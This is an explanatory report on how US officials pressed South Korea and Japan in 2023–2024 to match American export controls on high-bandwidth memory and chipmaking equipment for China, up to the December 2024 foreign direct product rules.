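# How US officials pressed South Korea and Japan to join chip and HBM export controls

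## Why US controls on China depend on South Korea and Japan

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, arguing that China could use them for military purposes and artificial intelligence. US law binds US companies directly, but some of the most important goods come from two US allies. South Korean firms make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is used in advanced AI processors, and Japanese firms make many of the machines in a modern chip factory. The Biden and Trump administrations have therefore pressed Seoul, Tokyo and the companies themselves to withhold the same goods. They have asked for matching controls, extended US rules to goods made abroad, and used their power over the permits that Korean-owned factories in China need for US equipment.

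Most of this work falls to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Under President Biden, Gina Raimondo was Commerce Secretary, Alan Estevez ran BIS as Under Secretary for Industry and Security, and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan shaped the policy from the White House. After President Trump took office in January 2025, Howard Lutnick became Commerce Secretary and Jeffrey Kessler succeeded Estevez.

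### High-bandwidth memory and its three makers

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory of a computer. Its makers stack several memory chips, connect them with tiny vertical channels called through-silicon vias, and place the stack beside the processor in a single package. This increases bandwidth, the amount of data that the memory can move to the processor in a given time. With slower memory, an AI processor can sit idle while it waits for data. This wastes money, because each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and a large data centre may hold 100,000 of them. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes HBM as part of the basic blueprint of all advanced AI chips. It cites an estimate by Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that HBM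 accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung had 50% and 33% of the market, and Micron of the United States had 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier the split was 64%, 15% and 21%. Samsung has gained on SK hynix, but the Korean companies' combined share has stayed at about four fifths. A ban on sales by Micron alone would have left China free to buy from SK hynix and Samsung. At the end of 2024, CSIS reported, the Chinese technology company Huawei was still getting the HBM for its AI chips from all three firms, most notably Samsung.

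China has its own memory industry. Its largest DRAM maker, CXMT, raised its share of the world DRAM market from 4% to 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, on Counterpoint Research's figures, though no Chinese firm yet appears in the HBM ranking. CXMT and Huawei are both trying to develop HBM with government support, according to *Tariffs, Tech Controls, and Techno-nationalism* (2026), a study by AMRO, the economic monitoring body for Southeast Asia, China, Japan and Korea. To succeed, they need suitable machines, including ones for making through-silicon vias, and restricting those machines depends on Japan more than on Korea.

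### Who makes the machines

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on a silicon wafer by repeatedly depositing a thin film of material, printing a pattern on it with light (lithography), etching away what the pattern leaves exposed, and cleaning and measuring the result. The industry calls this the front end. The back end covers testing, cutting and packaging the finished chips.

Japanese firms are strong in both front-end and back-end chipmaking equipment. Tokyo Electron is a major supplier of deposition and etching machines, as Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026) notes. Screen Holdings and Kokusai Electric also make front-end tools, Advantest makes inspection and test equipment, and Disco supplies back-end tools. Tokyo Electron competes directly with American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research in several of these product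 lines. The most advanced lithography machines come from ASML, a Dutch company, which is why most of the diplomacy involves the Netherlands as well as Japan.

Korea's part in equipment is much smaller. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Semiconductor* describes the country as a leader in memory but less developed in core materials, parts and equipment. South Korea does have toolmakers, such as SEMES, and CSIS identifies certain deposition tools as a category in which Korean firms could replace American ones in the Chinese market.

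Korean chipmakers are mostly buyers of chipmaking equipment. According to a Bank of Korea analysis reported in Financial News' *AI Reshapes the Semiconductor Export Map* (2026), the Netherlands supplied 26.0% of Korea's imports of this equipment, Japan 23.7% and the United States 16.9%. Samsung and SK hynix could not easily do without the American equipment, which gives US officials leverage over them.

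### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a particular item to a particular customer. Most goods don't need one. When BIS wants to stop a trade, it usually requires a licence rather than banning the trade outright, and announces that it will review applications with a "presumption of denial", which means exporters can apply but should expect a refusal. BIS can require a licence for sending an item to a particular destination, for a particular use, or for a particular customer. Its Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, often even for goods that anyone else in the same country could buy without one. Huawei has been on the list since 2019.

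The rules of October 2022 combined these methods. They restricted exports to China of the processors that train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of chipmaking equipment. CSIS describes two tiers of equipment controls. Exporters needed a licence to send any buyer in China machines useful only for advanced chips, but for machines also used in older production they needed one only for certain factories and uses. The strictest provision barred US firms from knowingly supplying almost any goods or services to a Chinese fab that made advanced chips. For memory chips, AMRO puts the threshold for "advanced" at DRAM of 18 nanometres or less and NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off, of more than roughly 128 layers.

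In October 2023, BIS extended the rules to slower processors that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2022 limits. It also applied the restrictions on AI chips to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they were buying, so a Chinese firm could no longer order the chips through a subsidiary in Vietnam, for example.

Neither set of rules stopped all HBM sales to China, and Chinese firms kept buying it in large volumes. The equipment controls had a different weakness. If a foreign competitor made a machine comparable to a restricted American one, Chinese customers could buy that instead, which trade officials call backfilling. This is the worst outcome for the US, because its firms lose revenue that pays for their research while China loses very little. In December 2024, Raimondo said in remarks quoted by CSIS that she had to "make damn sure" that Chinese buyers could not simply turn to Japanese,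 Korean or European suppliers.

How much backfilling took place is harder to establish. Fortune (2023) reported that China's share of Tokyo Electron's quarterly sales had jumped from 24% to 43% in a year. The growth came from Chinese demand for less advanced machines, which neither American nor Japanese rules barred, so it does not prove that Tokyo Electron replaced forbidden American tools. But permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate. Analysts at SemiAnalysis, whom CSIS cites, argue that most tools for 7-nanometre chips, the generation that China's leading chipmaker SMIC makes for Huawei, can plausibly also be used to make much older 28-nanometre chips. A buyer can therefore claim to want a tool for the older chips while intending to make the newer ones. SemiAnalysis made this complaint about American toolmakers as well as Japanese ones, so matching controls in Japan could close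 only part of the gap.

### Why US officials could not use the usual channels

Governments normally coordinate controls of this kind through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that has kept common lists of arms and "dual-use" goods (civilian goods with military uses) since 1996. Its members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Russia. The group changes its lists only by consensus, so any member can block an addition, and Russia was very unlikely to help the United States restrict China's chip industry after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The arrangement also wasn't designed for a collective embargo on one country and has no mechanism for one. Its lists describe goods, and each member decides under its own law whether to license a given sale.

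South Korea and Japan had long built their national control lists mainly from those of Wassenaar and similar bodies. A government that adopts an agreed international list can tell Beijing that it is only keeping a general commitment. Without such a list, each government would have to add the items on its own authority, and China could hold it directly responsible.

US officials turned instead to plurilateral controls, in which a small group of countries that make the relevant goods adopt matching rules outside the formal regimes. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which together accounted for most of the advanced equipment market, reached an understanding in January 2023 that did not include South Korea.

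The United States could also act without a foreign government's consent by using the foreign direct product rule (FDPR). Under this rule, BIS can control a foreign-made item because US technology, software or equipment went into making it. In 2020 the first Trump administration used a rule of this type to stop TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, from producing chips that Huawei had designed. TSMC's fabs are in Taiwan, but it relied heavily on American machines. The same reasoning covers Samsung and SK hynix, which use US equipment to make all their chips. Some Chinese firms ignore the rule, but a company from an allied country has more to lose because it faces legal penalties and financial risk if it defies US controls.

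BIS applied an FDPR to advanced processors in October 2022 but did not bring HBM or broad classes of foreign chipmaking equipment under such rules until December 2024. Allied governments often complain when the United States extends its law to their companies. For those two years, US officials relied on persuasion for HBM and equipment, while keeping the option of applying an FDPR.

### What Korea and Japan stand to lose

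Chips made up 24.4% of South Korea's exports in 2025, according to AMRO. The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026) reports that they made up almost half in October 2026, after a steep rise in memory prices. China is the largest customer. Its share of Korean chip exports, which usually includes Hong Kong because many chips pass through there on their way to the mainland, fell from 61.6% in 2020 to 51.7% in 2024, according to trade association data in Asia News Network's *South Korea’s chip exports to China slow amid surge in Taiwan shipments*. The share was about 45% in the first four months of 2026, based on official Korean figures cited by Vietnam's WTO Center. It recovered to 52.3% in August 2026, or $24.4 billion of chips, according to ministry data in 권 (2026), *수출 절반이 반도체인데, 그 절반은 중국행…커지는 '쏠림 리스크'*.

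The Bank of Korea, in an analysis reported by Financial News, traces the long decline to the AI boom. Korean memory increasingly goes to Taiwan, where TSMC packages it with Nvidia's processors, and Taiwan's share of Korean chip exports rose from 9.0% in 2022 to 19.9% in 2025. Export controls are not the main cause. Most of the remaining trade with China falls outside the US restrictions, which leave Korean firms free to sell ordinary memory there, but Beijing could target that trade in retaliation.

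Japan's exposure to China is mainly through sales of chipmaking equipment. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales reached 50% in April to June 2024 but had fallen to 27% by January to March 2026, according to figures from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, cited by the Chinese state-run Global Times. TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026), also citing Nikkei, reports that the five companies sold ¥1.47 trillion ($9.1 billion) of equipment to China in the year to March 2026. This was 12% less than the year before and their first decline.

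Chinese experts in the Global Times say that Japan's own curbs are backfiring. Nikkei attributes the decline to Beijing's promotion of domestic suppliers, and TrendForce adds that chipmakers in China must now buy more than half of the equipment for new production lines domestically. The two explanations are hard to separate because both the controls and China's own toolmakers have concentrated on front-end tools, sales of which fell by nearly a fifth while some back-end makers grew. Either way, a Japanese firm that gives up a Chinese customer today has reason to doubt that it will get the customer back.

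Korea has a second exposure, for which the Japanese toolmakers have no real counterpart. Samsung and SK hynix make a large part of their memory inside China, in three fabs for which AMRO gives estimates from industry reports:

| Fab | Owner | Product | Share of the owner's worldwide output of that product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND flash | 30–40% |
| Wuxi | SK hynix | DRAM | 35–40% |
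| Dalian (formerly Intel's) | SK hynix | NAND flash | 35–37% |

The German Marshall Fund's *South Korea as a Case Study in US Techno-Economic Statecraft* gives older figures that put Wuxi at 13% of world DRAM capacity and Xi'an at 15% of world NAND capacity. According to TrendForce, the plants make general-purpose chips, not HBM. But the October 2022 rules apply to advanced memory production in China regardless of who owns the fab, so the Korean plants needed US permission to keep receiving American machines. BIS granted it, first through temporary waivers and later through a standing authorisation called validated end-user (VEU) status. Because BIS can withdraw that permission, US officials gained a means of pressure on Korean companies that they did not have on Tokyo Electron.

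The two allies also differ in how they see the threat. South Korea shares American concerns about China's misuse of technology but does not see China as an imminent danger to its security, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Strengthening Strategic Technology Cooperation Between South Korea and the United States*, the summary of a November 2023 workshop. China has punished South Korea economically before, and Korean policymakers have been cautious since. In one poll that the German Marshall Fund cites, 91% of South Koreans said they would rather align with the United States than with China. But in a 2023 Hankook Ilbo newspaper survey, which the Council on Foreign Relations summary reports, 63.2% agreed that Korea should not accept economic losses in its chip industry even if refusing caused problems for the alliance.

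## Requests and talks, 2023 to 2024

For most of 2023 and 2024, US officials tried to persuade allied governments to match the American rules. The governments said little about it, though ministries sometimes confirmed that a meeting had taken place. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg and Reuters what the Americans had asked for. The talks are well documented, but several specific requests are known only from anonymous accounts.

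### The January 2023 understanding and Japan's controls

Talks in Washington ended with an agreement on 27 January 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023). Its unnamed sources said that Japan and the Netherlands would extend some of the October 2022 equipment controls to their own companies, including Tokyo Electron, Nikon and ASML, and that nobody planned a public announcement. *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch* (Durbin and Madhani, 2023) also relied on an unnamed source. The White House publicly confirmed much less. National Security Council spokesman John Kirby said officials from the three countries had been talking for several days at Sullivan's initiative, Arab News reported. He left it to Japan and the Netherlands to describe the result.

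Japan made its side of the bargain public on 23 May 2023, when its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issued rules requiring a licence to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The rules took effect on 23 July. IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* lists eleven types of deposition equipment, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. According to DIGITIMES, METI said the list included equipment for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced kind, and for 3D-stacked memory.

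The rules do not name China. CSIS, which translated them, noted that they apply to all destinations, and the minister in charge said in March 2023 that Japan had no specific country in mind. But according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan’s New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*, exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. China is not one of them, so its orders face the full procedure. Japan could therefore restrict sales to China while telling Beijing that it had not targeted any country.

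Japan's controls were also looser than the American ones. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* quotes Senate testimony from February 2023 by Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, who listed gaps in the three-country deal. Japanese and Dutch citizens could still help Chinese fabs make advanced chips. Neither government would block sales to particular Chinese companies, as the United States does through the Entity List, or stop supplies to Chinese firms building their own chipmaking equipment. Japan did not adopt a presumption of denial, so its officials could approve sales that BIS would normally refuse.

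The delay in enforcement also mattered. Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan began enforcement only in July and the Netherlands in September. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July, most of it from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites.

### Raimondo's public case and the request to Seoul

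Raimondo made her complaint public on 2 December 2023, at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. The Asia Business Daily's *US Secretary Raimondo* reported that she asked what good it did to stop American companies from making money if China could get the technology from Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. She called for something like COCOM, the Cold War committee through which Western countries kept strategic goods from the Communist bloc. Breaking Defense reported her explanation that allies had become more important because her department was moving from blocking individual Chinese companies, which could set up new ones, to denying China whole classes of technology. Such controls fail if even one major producer stays out.

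Senior export control officials from the United States, Japan and South Korea met in February 2024. On 11 March, Raimondo told reporters in Manila that the US would "do whatever it takes", including expanding its controls. *U.S. will ‘do whatever it takes’ to curb China’s access* (Calonzo and Heijmans, 2024) reports her remarks and cites Bloomberg's earlier reports that Washington was pressing Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany to tighten their restrictions. Two notable gaps were that Japanese and Dutch engineers could still do some repairs on machines in China and that spare parts were still getting through.

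The first detailed account of what Washington wanted from Seoul appeared on 2 April 2024. *U.S. pushes South Korea to follow its lead and tighten export controls* (Hawkins and Kim, 2024), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that US officials had asked South Korea to restrict exports of equipment and technology for making logic chips (processors) more advanced than 14 nanometres and DRAM more advanced than 18 nanometres. These are roughly the thresholds of the October 2022 rules. The reported request did not cover Korean sales of HBM. South Korea was an obvious country to ask because it was the second-largest exporter of chipmaking materials and parts to China, after Japan.

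US officials hoped for an agreement before the G7 summit in mid-June. BIS did not respond to questions about the report, and the Korean trade ministry declined to comment. Only China's government responded publicly. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Wang Wenbin, said the next day that he hoped Seoul would make "independent decisions". South Korea's trade minister, Cheong In-kyo, had told reporters in March that his government was reviewing its controls on chip equipment through a multinational framework, and that any new curbs would take months.

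### Estevez's trip and the ministers' meeting in June 2024

In June 2024 Estevez went to The Hague and then to Tokyo. The Dutch foreign ministry confirmed a meeting on 17 June and called it part of continuing talks on export policy and security. METI said only that it had various exchanges with the United States. According to one unnamed person cited in *US pushes Netherlands, Japan to further restrict chipmaking equipment to China* (Freifeld, 2024), Washington wanted to control more types of equipment and was discussing whether to add 11 Chinese fabs to a restricted list that then had five.

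The link to HBM comes from unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report, which Air Freight News published as *US seeks allies' help in curbing China's AI memory chip progress*. They said Estevez would draw attention to Chinese fabs developing HBM. The report named Huawei, CXMT and Wuhan Xinxin as companies working on it. Chipmakers use ASML and Tokyo Electron machines to produce the DRAM in HBM. If Chinese firms could keep buying those machines, a ban on finished HBM would work only until they learned to make their own.

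Estevez also planned to ask Japan and the Netherlands again to stop their companies from maintaining and repairing advanced machines in China. US rules already barred American toolmakers from such work at advanced Chinese fabs. Chipmaking machines need regular servicing, so a ban would affect equipment that China had already bought, which export licences cannot do. Both governments were resisting, according to Bloomberg's sources. They wanted more time to judge the effect of the existing curbs and wanted to see who won the US presidential election in November.

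The election seems to have mattered for the Dutch, at least. Two former senior Biden officials later told Bloomberg that the Dutch government had reached a handshake agreement to limit maintenance in China but backed away after Trump won, as Fortune (2025) reported.

On 26 June, Raimondo hosted her Japanese and Korean counterparts, Saito Ken and Ahn Duk-geun, at the first meeting of the three countries' commerce and industry ministers. In the *Joint Statement* published by the U.S. Department of Commerce, the ministers said they wanted to "deepen our coordination of export controls on advanced technologies". They welcomed two memoranda from April on sharing information about illicit technology transfer, and noted that the export control officials who met in February had agreed to cooperate on controls for critical and emerging technologies. The statement does not mention China or HBM, and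 it commits Seoul to none of the measures Hawkins and Kim had described. The ministers were more specific about their worries over supplies of gallium, germanium and graphite, whose export China had restricted in 2023.

### The summer warning

On 16 July 2024, Bloomberg reported that US officials had told allies they were considering using the FDPR, the rule that extends US controls to foreign-made goods, against companies such as Tokyo Electron and ASML. antidumping.vn's *US considers tougher trade rules in China chip crackdown, Bloomberg News reports* (2024) carries the Reuters summary. According to van Gerven (2024), in *More China restrictions loom as ASML posts upbeat Q2 results*, the US would apply the rule if Japan and the Netherlands kept letting their toolmakers service certain machines in Chinese fabs. All of this came from unnamed sources, who also said that allies regarded the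 rule as "draconian".

The threat looked weaker two weeks later, when Reuters' sources said a draft rule would extend US control over equipment from countries such as Israel, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia but would spare Japan, the Netherlands and, at that stage, South Korea. RTÉ's *New US rule on foreign chip equipment exports to China* reported that Tokyo Electron's shares closed 7.4% higher on the news. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Tokyo Electron Dodge New US Chip Export Rules, For Now* (2024) cautioned that the plans could still change. The think tank CEPA, which opposed using the rule on allies, interpreted the exemptions as a retreat by officials who had realised the rule would undercut their own diplomacy.

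That may be too strong, because the administration never gave up the option of using the FDPR. In early September, a senior official told Bloomberg that the US would prefer a diplomatic solution with Japan but would not rule out the rule. Because a draft exempted Japan, Tokyo could also lose that exemption if the talks failed.

On 13 August, two California Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Alex Padilla, wrote to the Commerce Department that they were "deeply concerned" about the harm unilateral controls were doing to US companies. They urged the administration to use every form of leverage to win allied cooperation, and said they would support tariffs on competing foreign tools if necessary, according to *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls* (Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki, 2024).

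### The September 2024 rule and its licence exception

On 5 September 2024, BIS published a rule requiring licences to export four groups of items to any country: quantum computers and their components, certain advanced chipmaking equipment, metal 3D printing equipment, and technology for gate-all-around transistors, a design used in the newest processors. To reward countries with equivalent controls, the rule also created a licence exception for them, Implemented Export Controls (IEC). Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* (2024) describes the arrangement as a new plurilateral control regime.

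The exception works item by item. If a government adopts a control equivalent to the American one on a type of etching machine, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) marks that country as eligible for that machine in a table on its website. Exporters can then ship the machine there without applying for a US licence. If the same government has not yet controlled quantum computers, shipments of those still need a licence. BIS's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) said that several countries had already announced or adopted equivalent controls and that BIS expected others to follow.

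The first list of eligible countries consisted of close Western European allies plus Australia and Japan, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum*. South Korea was not on it. But the penalty for staying out was mild. BIS would presume approval for exports to one group of partner countries, presume denial for China and Russia, and decide most other applications case by case, according to EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies*. A country that matched the controls mainly saved its companies time and paperwork, a modest benefit for a government worried about its largest export market.

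### Estevez's speech of 10 September 2024

Five days after BIS published the rule, Estevez publicly made his requests to South Korea at the Korea-US Economic Security Conference in Washington. He warned that China could put AI to military use and said it should not obtain advanced processors such as Nvidia's or train large language models on them. He also said that two of the three companies that make HBM were Korean and that it was important to have that capacity available "for our own needs as well as the needs of our allies". Jo (2024), in *US ups pressure on South Korea to join China chip curbs*, and The Asia Business Daily, in *US Urges South Korea to Develop HBM for US Alliance*, both understood him to mean that Korean companies should supply allies instead of China.

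His second request concerned the quantum, chipmaking and 3D printing controls in the new rule. Estevez said that other countries had already announced matching measures and that he hoped South Korea would soon do the same. He stressed that governments had discussed these controls "in a multilateral way". He also confirmed that the US was considering restrictions on equipment for multi-patterning, in which a chipmaker exposes the same layer several times to print finer circuits. The technique is slow and wasteful, but SMIC used it to make advanced chips for Huawei without EUV machines.

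Estevez could point to a published rule, a list of participants and a benefit for joining when he made the request on quantum and chipmaking items. But no country, including the United States, had published a control on HBM when he made that request. Korean chipmakers spent the next day trying to work out whether he had just announced one, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Signals Additional Sanctions on Chinese HBM... Korean Companies on Alert*.

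### Seoul's reply

Cheong, who also attended the conference, responded the same day, telling reporters that export curbs "can have a big impact on us" because two of the three HBM makers are Korean. He would not comment further before Washington made an official announcement, but he expected the two governments to discuss the matter and said Estevez had promised to address Korean companies' concerns. In an interview a few weeks earlier, published in the South China Morning Post's *South Korea seeks incentives from US to curb semiconductor exports to China*, he had said that countries and companies that complied in good faith should get "some kind of carrots".

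The value of the HBM trade with China is uncertain because neither Samsung nor SK hynix published figures for it. An industry official told Jo that the companies' sales to China were so small that losing them would have little effect, but a Reuters source estimated that China had taken about 30% of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half of 2024. Both could be true, because HBM was only part of Samsung's business. Still, the estimate suggests that Samsung had far more to lose than SK hynix, whose output had largely been booked by American AI companies. Korean industry also worried that losing Chinese demand would lower HBM prices everywhere.

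South Korea's wider trade with China mattered more. Samsung's sales in China rose by 81.6% in the first half of 2024 and SK hynix's by 121.7%. Analysts suspected this was partly because Chinese buyers were stockpiling before new US rules. Kim Yang-paeng of the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade told Jo that South Korea, unlike Japan and the Netherlands, could not align fully with US controls because it relied so much on exports to China. Officials in Seoul also feared that Beijing would penalise Korean companies operating in China.

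Korean law was a smaller obstacle than Cheong's appeal to a multinational framework might suggest. CSIS found that US allies, including South Korea, can generally control chips and equipment not on any multilateral list, and concluded that a lack of legal authority alone could not explain why they had not followed Washington. Their powers are narrower than BIS's, particularly over foreign-made goods and how buyers use an item. But Seoul had already used a separate law on industrial technology to stop firms from transferring know-how to China when the transfers threatened Korean competitiveness.

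A multinational framework did offer some political cover, since a Korean government that adopted the September controls would be joining Japan, Australia and several European states. But only American and Korean companies made HBM in quantity, so if Seoul restricted it and Beijing chose to retaliate, no third country would have been imposing the same controls alongside South Korea.

### Tokyo's reply

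Japan was more exposed through its imports from China. On 2 September 2024, Leonard and colleagues reported that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Their sources said Toyota had privately told Japanese officials that it feared China would cut off minerals essential for making cars. Toyota had invested in TSMC's new chip plant in Kumamoto and had a say in chip policy, so the Japanese government had to weigh carmakers' interests as well as Tokyo Electron's.

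The reports of these threats come from anonymous sources. In public, China's foreign ministry said only that it opposed attempts to politicise trade and draw other countries into a technology blockade. But Japan had reason to take the possibility seriously. Beijing had temporarily stopped shipping rare earths to Japan in 2010, after a confrontation in disputed waters, and had imposed curbs on gallium, germanium and graphite in 2023. US officials also took it seriously and worked with Tokyo on a plan to secure mineral supplies. They expected a deal by the end of 2024.

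A later Chinese measure shows how much harm a trade dispute can do to Japan's chip suppliers, though it is not evidence that Beijing carried out its 2024 threats. On 8 September 2026, China began demanding cash deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used to put thin films on chips. Beijing said Japanese companies had dumped the chemical on its market and harmed Chinese producers, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026).

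### How well the security argument holds up

Estevez gave the fullest version of the American case at a public CSIS event in January 2025, transcribed as *Reflecting on the Commerce Department’s Role in Protecting Critical Technology*. He said that AI can improve military command, targeting, logistics and autonomous weapons, and that future models will help with cyberattacks and the development of biological agents. China needs advanced chips to build such models, he said, so the controls aim to keep it from using American and allied technology to build them.

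The best-supported claim about these controls is that they need allies' cooperation. Chinese buyers stockpiled Japanese and Dutch equipment in the months before the 2023 rules took effect, and US rules covering only American machines could not have prevented this. The case for cooperation is even stronger for HBM, because two Korean companies dominated supply.

It is harder to say how much security the allies would have gained by giving up sales. Estevez did not expect the controls to stop China from developing advanced models, and described them as "a hurdle, a bump in the path". A delay can be valuable if it lasts through a dangerous period, but Korean and Japanese companies might permanently lose Chinese customers as a result of the controls. Chinese officials argued that containment would only make their country more determined to become self-reliant. They had an interest in saying so,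 but Estevez also expected Chinese engineers to find ways around the controls.

CSIS's account of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek can be used to argue for or against export controls. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia H800 chips, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023. A supporter of controls could argue that Washington should have restricted the H800 sooner. A sceptic in Seoul or Tokyo could reply that a Chinese company produced a competitive model with weaker chips, so withholding a few more components might not have achieved much.

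American officials also made their case harder to accept by mixing security with competition. In the same speech in which she asked for allied help, Raimondo said that the United States was a couple of years ahead of China and added, "No way are we going to let them catch up" (Van Gerven, *US Secretary laments lack of support among allies for export curbs*). This aim is broader than keeping AI from the Chinese military. Lofgren and Padilla went further, calling the security benefits of unilateral controls "questionable" while asking for pressure on the foreign companies that compete with Californian toolmakers. A control can protect both security and American market share, but Tokyo Electron had reason to ask which of these aims justified the cost it was bearing.

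## The December 2024 rules: match US controls or be covered by them

On 2 December 2024, seven weeks before the Biden administration left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped waiting for Seoul to control HBM and extended US jurisdiction to HBM made abroad. It also applied the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to foreign chipmaking equipment, as US officials had warned allies in July that they might. BIS exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea, from most of the equipment provisions. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) contains these controls, and a companion rule added companies to the Entity List. The controls took effect the same day, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with the main provisions on HBM and foreign equipment.

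### The control on HBM

BIS added entry 3A090.c to its control list, which defines HBM by "memory bandwidth density", the gigabytes a stack can move per second divided by its area in square millimetres. Exporting a stack with a density above 2 to China requires a licence.

Even an early HBM2 stack, of the kind SK hynix introduced in the mid-2010s, exceeds the threshold. Its 1,024 data lines each carry 2 gigabits per second, for a total of 256 gigabytes per second. The stack measures about 7.75 by 11.87 millimetres, or 92 square millimetres, so its bandwidth density is about 2.8 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack moves 819 gigabytes per second from a slightly larger area, for a density of around 7. BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold.

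BIS chose density because a limit on bandwidth alone would have been easy to avoid. A manufacturer could have split one large stack into two small ones, each below the limit, and placed both beside the processor. Each small stack would have half the bandwidth and half the area, so its density would be the same as the large stack's.

BIS applies a presumption of denial to licence applications if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, and a presumption of approval for other companies' operations there. A Chinese company also needs a licence to receive HBM outside China. No exporting country is exempt from these rules, and an existing FDPR for advanced computing items extends them to foreign-made HBM, including that of Samsung and SK hynix.

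A licence exception covers HBM with a density below 3.3, which would include the HBM2 stack above. Only companies headquartered in the United States or one of its close partners, including South Korea, can use it. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must ship it straight to the site that will package it. In most cases the finished chip must also fall below the US limits for AI processors. If the packaging site doesn't belong to a company from the United States or a partner country, it must send the finished chips back to the exporter, who counts the HBM units in them. If there is a discrepancy of more than 1%, the exporter must halt further shipments until it explains the discrepancy, and it has 60 days to resolve the problem or report it to BIS.

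HBM already packaged with a processor falls outside 3A090.c if the combined chip's main function is processing. BIS instead applies its processor limits to the whole chip. A Chinese company could therefore still buy HBM attached to a processor weak enough to export, but not the same HBM on its own. BIS explained that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM, so it was concerned about loose stacks that Chinese designers could put beside their own processors. To prevent evasion, the control still covers HBM attached to a logic chip that serves only as its control interface.

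BIS also made it harder for Chinese companies to produce HBM themselves by changing its definition of advanced DRAM. Manufacturers could get around the old 18-nanometre threshold by stacking chips or using more compact memory cells. The new definition covers DRAM with a cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, so a fab that stacks older DRAM into HBM can now count as advanced.

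The immediate effect on Samsung and SK hynix was that they could no longer legally sell stand-alone HBM to Chinese AI chip designers. This may have contributed to Samsung's low share of the world HBM market in mid-2025. But that share more than doubled over the following year with the control still in place, so access to Chinese buyers can't have been decisive.

### The two equipment rules

The December package contained two new FDPRs for chipmaking equipment. The equipment rule covers a short list of advanced machines going to any buyer in China. The Footnote 5 rule covers a longer list, but only for companies that BIS has marked with a "Footnote 5" on the Entity List because of their role in advanced chip production.

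Both rules apply to a foreign-made machine if it has one of three connections to the United States:

- US technology or software of specified types went directly into making it.
- It came from a plant whose essential machinery is itself a product of such technology.
- It contains a component, such as a computer chip, that came from such a plant.

The third connection is by far the broadest. US-derived machines are so common in chip factories that BIS told exporters to presume any chip was made with at least one. A machine containing even one chip therefore raises a "red flag", which the exporter must resolve before shipping the machine. Modern chipmaking machines contain many chips, so a toolmaker would struggle to escape either rule by removing American parts.

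Suppose a company wants to sell a Chinese memory maker an etching machine for the through-silicon vias in HBM. The machine cuts holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, quickly and evenly enough to meet the rule's other specifications. It contains ordinary control chips.

If a Japanese company ships the machine from Japan to China, the shipment meets the equipment rule's criteria because the machine is on the rule's list and its chips provide the US connection. But the exporter doesn't need a US licence because Japan is an exempt country, so whether the sale can go ahead depends only on Japanese law.

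A Korean company that ships the same machine from South Korea is not exempt, so it needs a US licence unless South Korea has an equivalent control. BIS counts a control as equivalent only if South Korea puts the machine on its own control list and applies the same licence review policy as the United States. Otherwise, BIS reviews the application case by case, or under a separate and generally stricter policy if the buyer makes advanced chips.

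The exemption depends more on the exporter's location than on its nationality. A Korean company's subsidiary in Japan could ship the machine without a US licence, but a Japanese company's subsidiary in South Korea could not. Chinese-owned exporters can't use the exemption anywhere.

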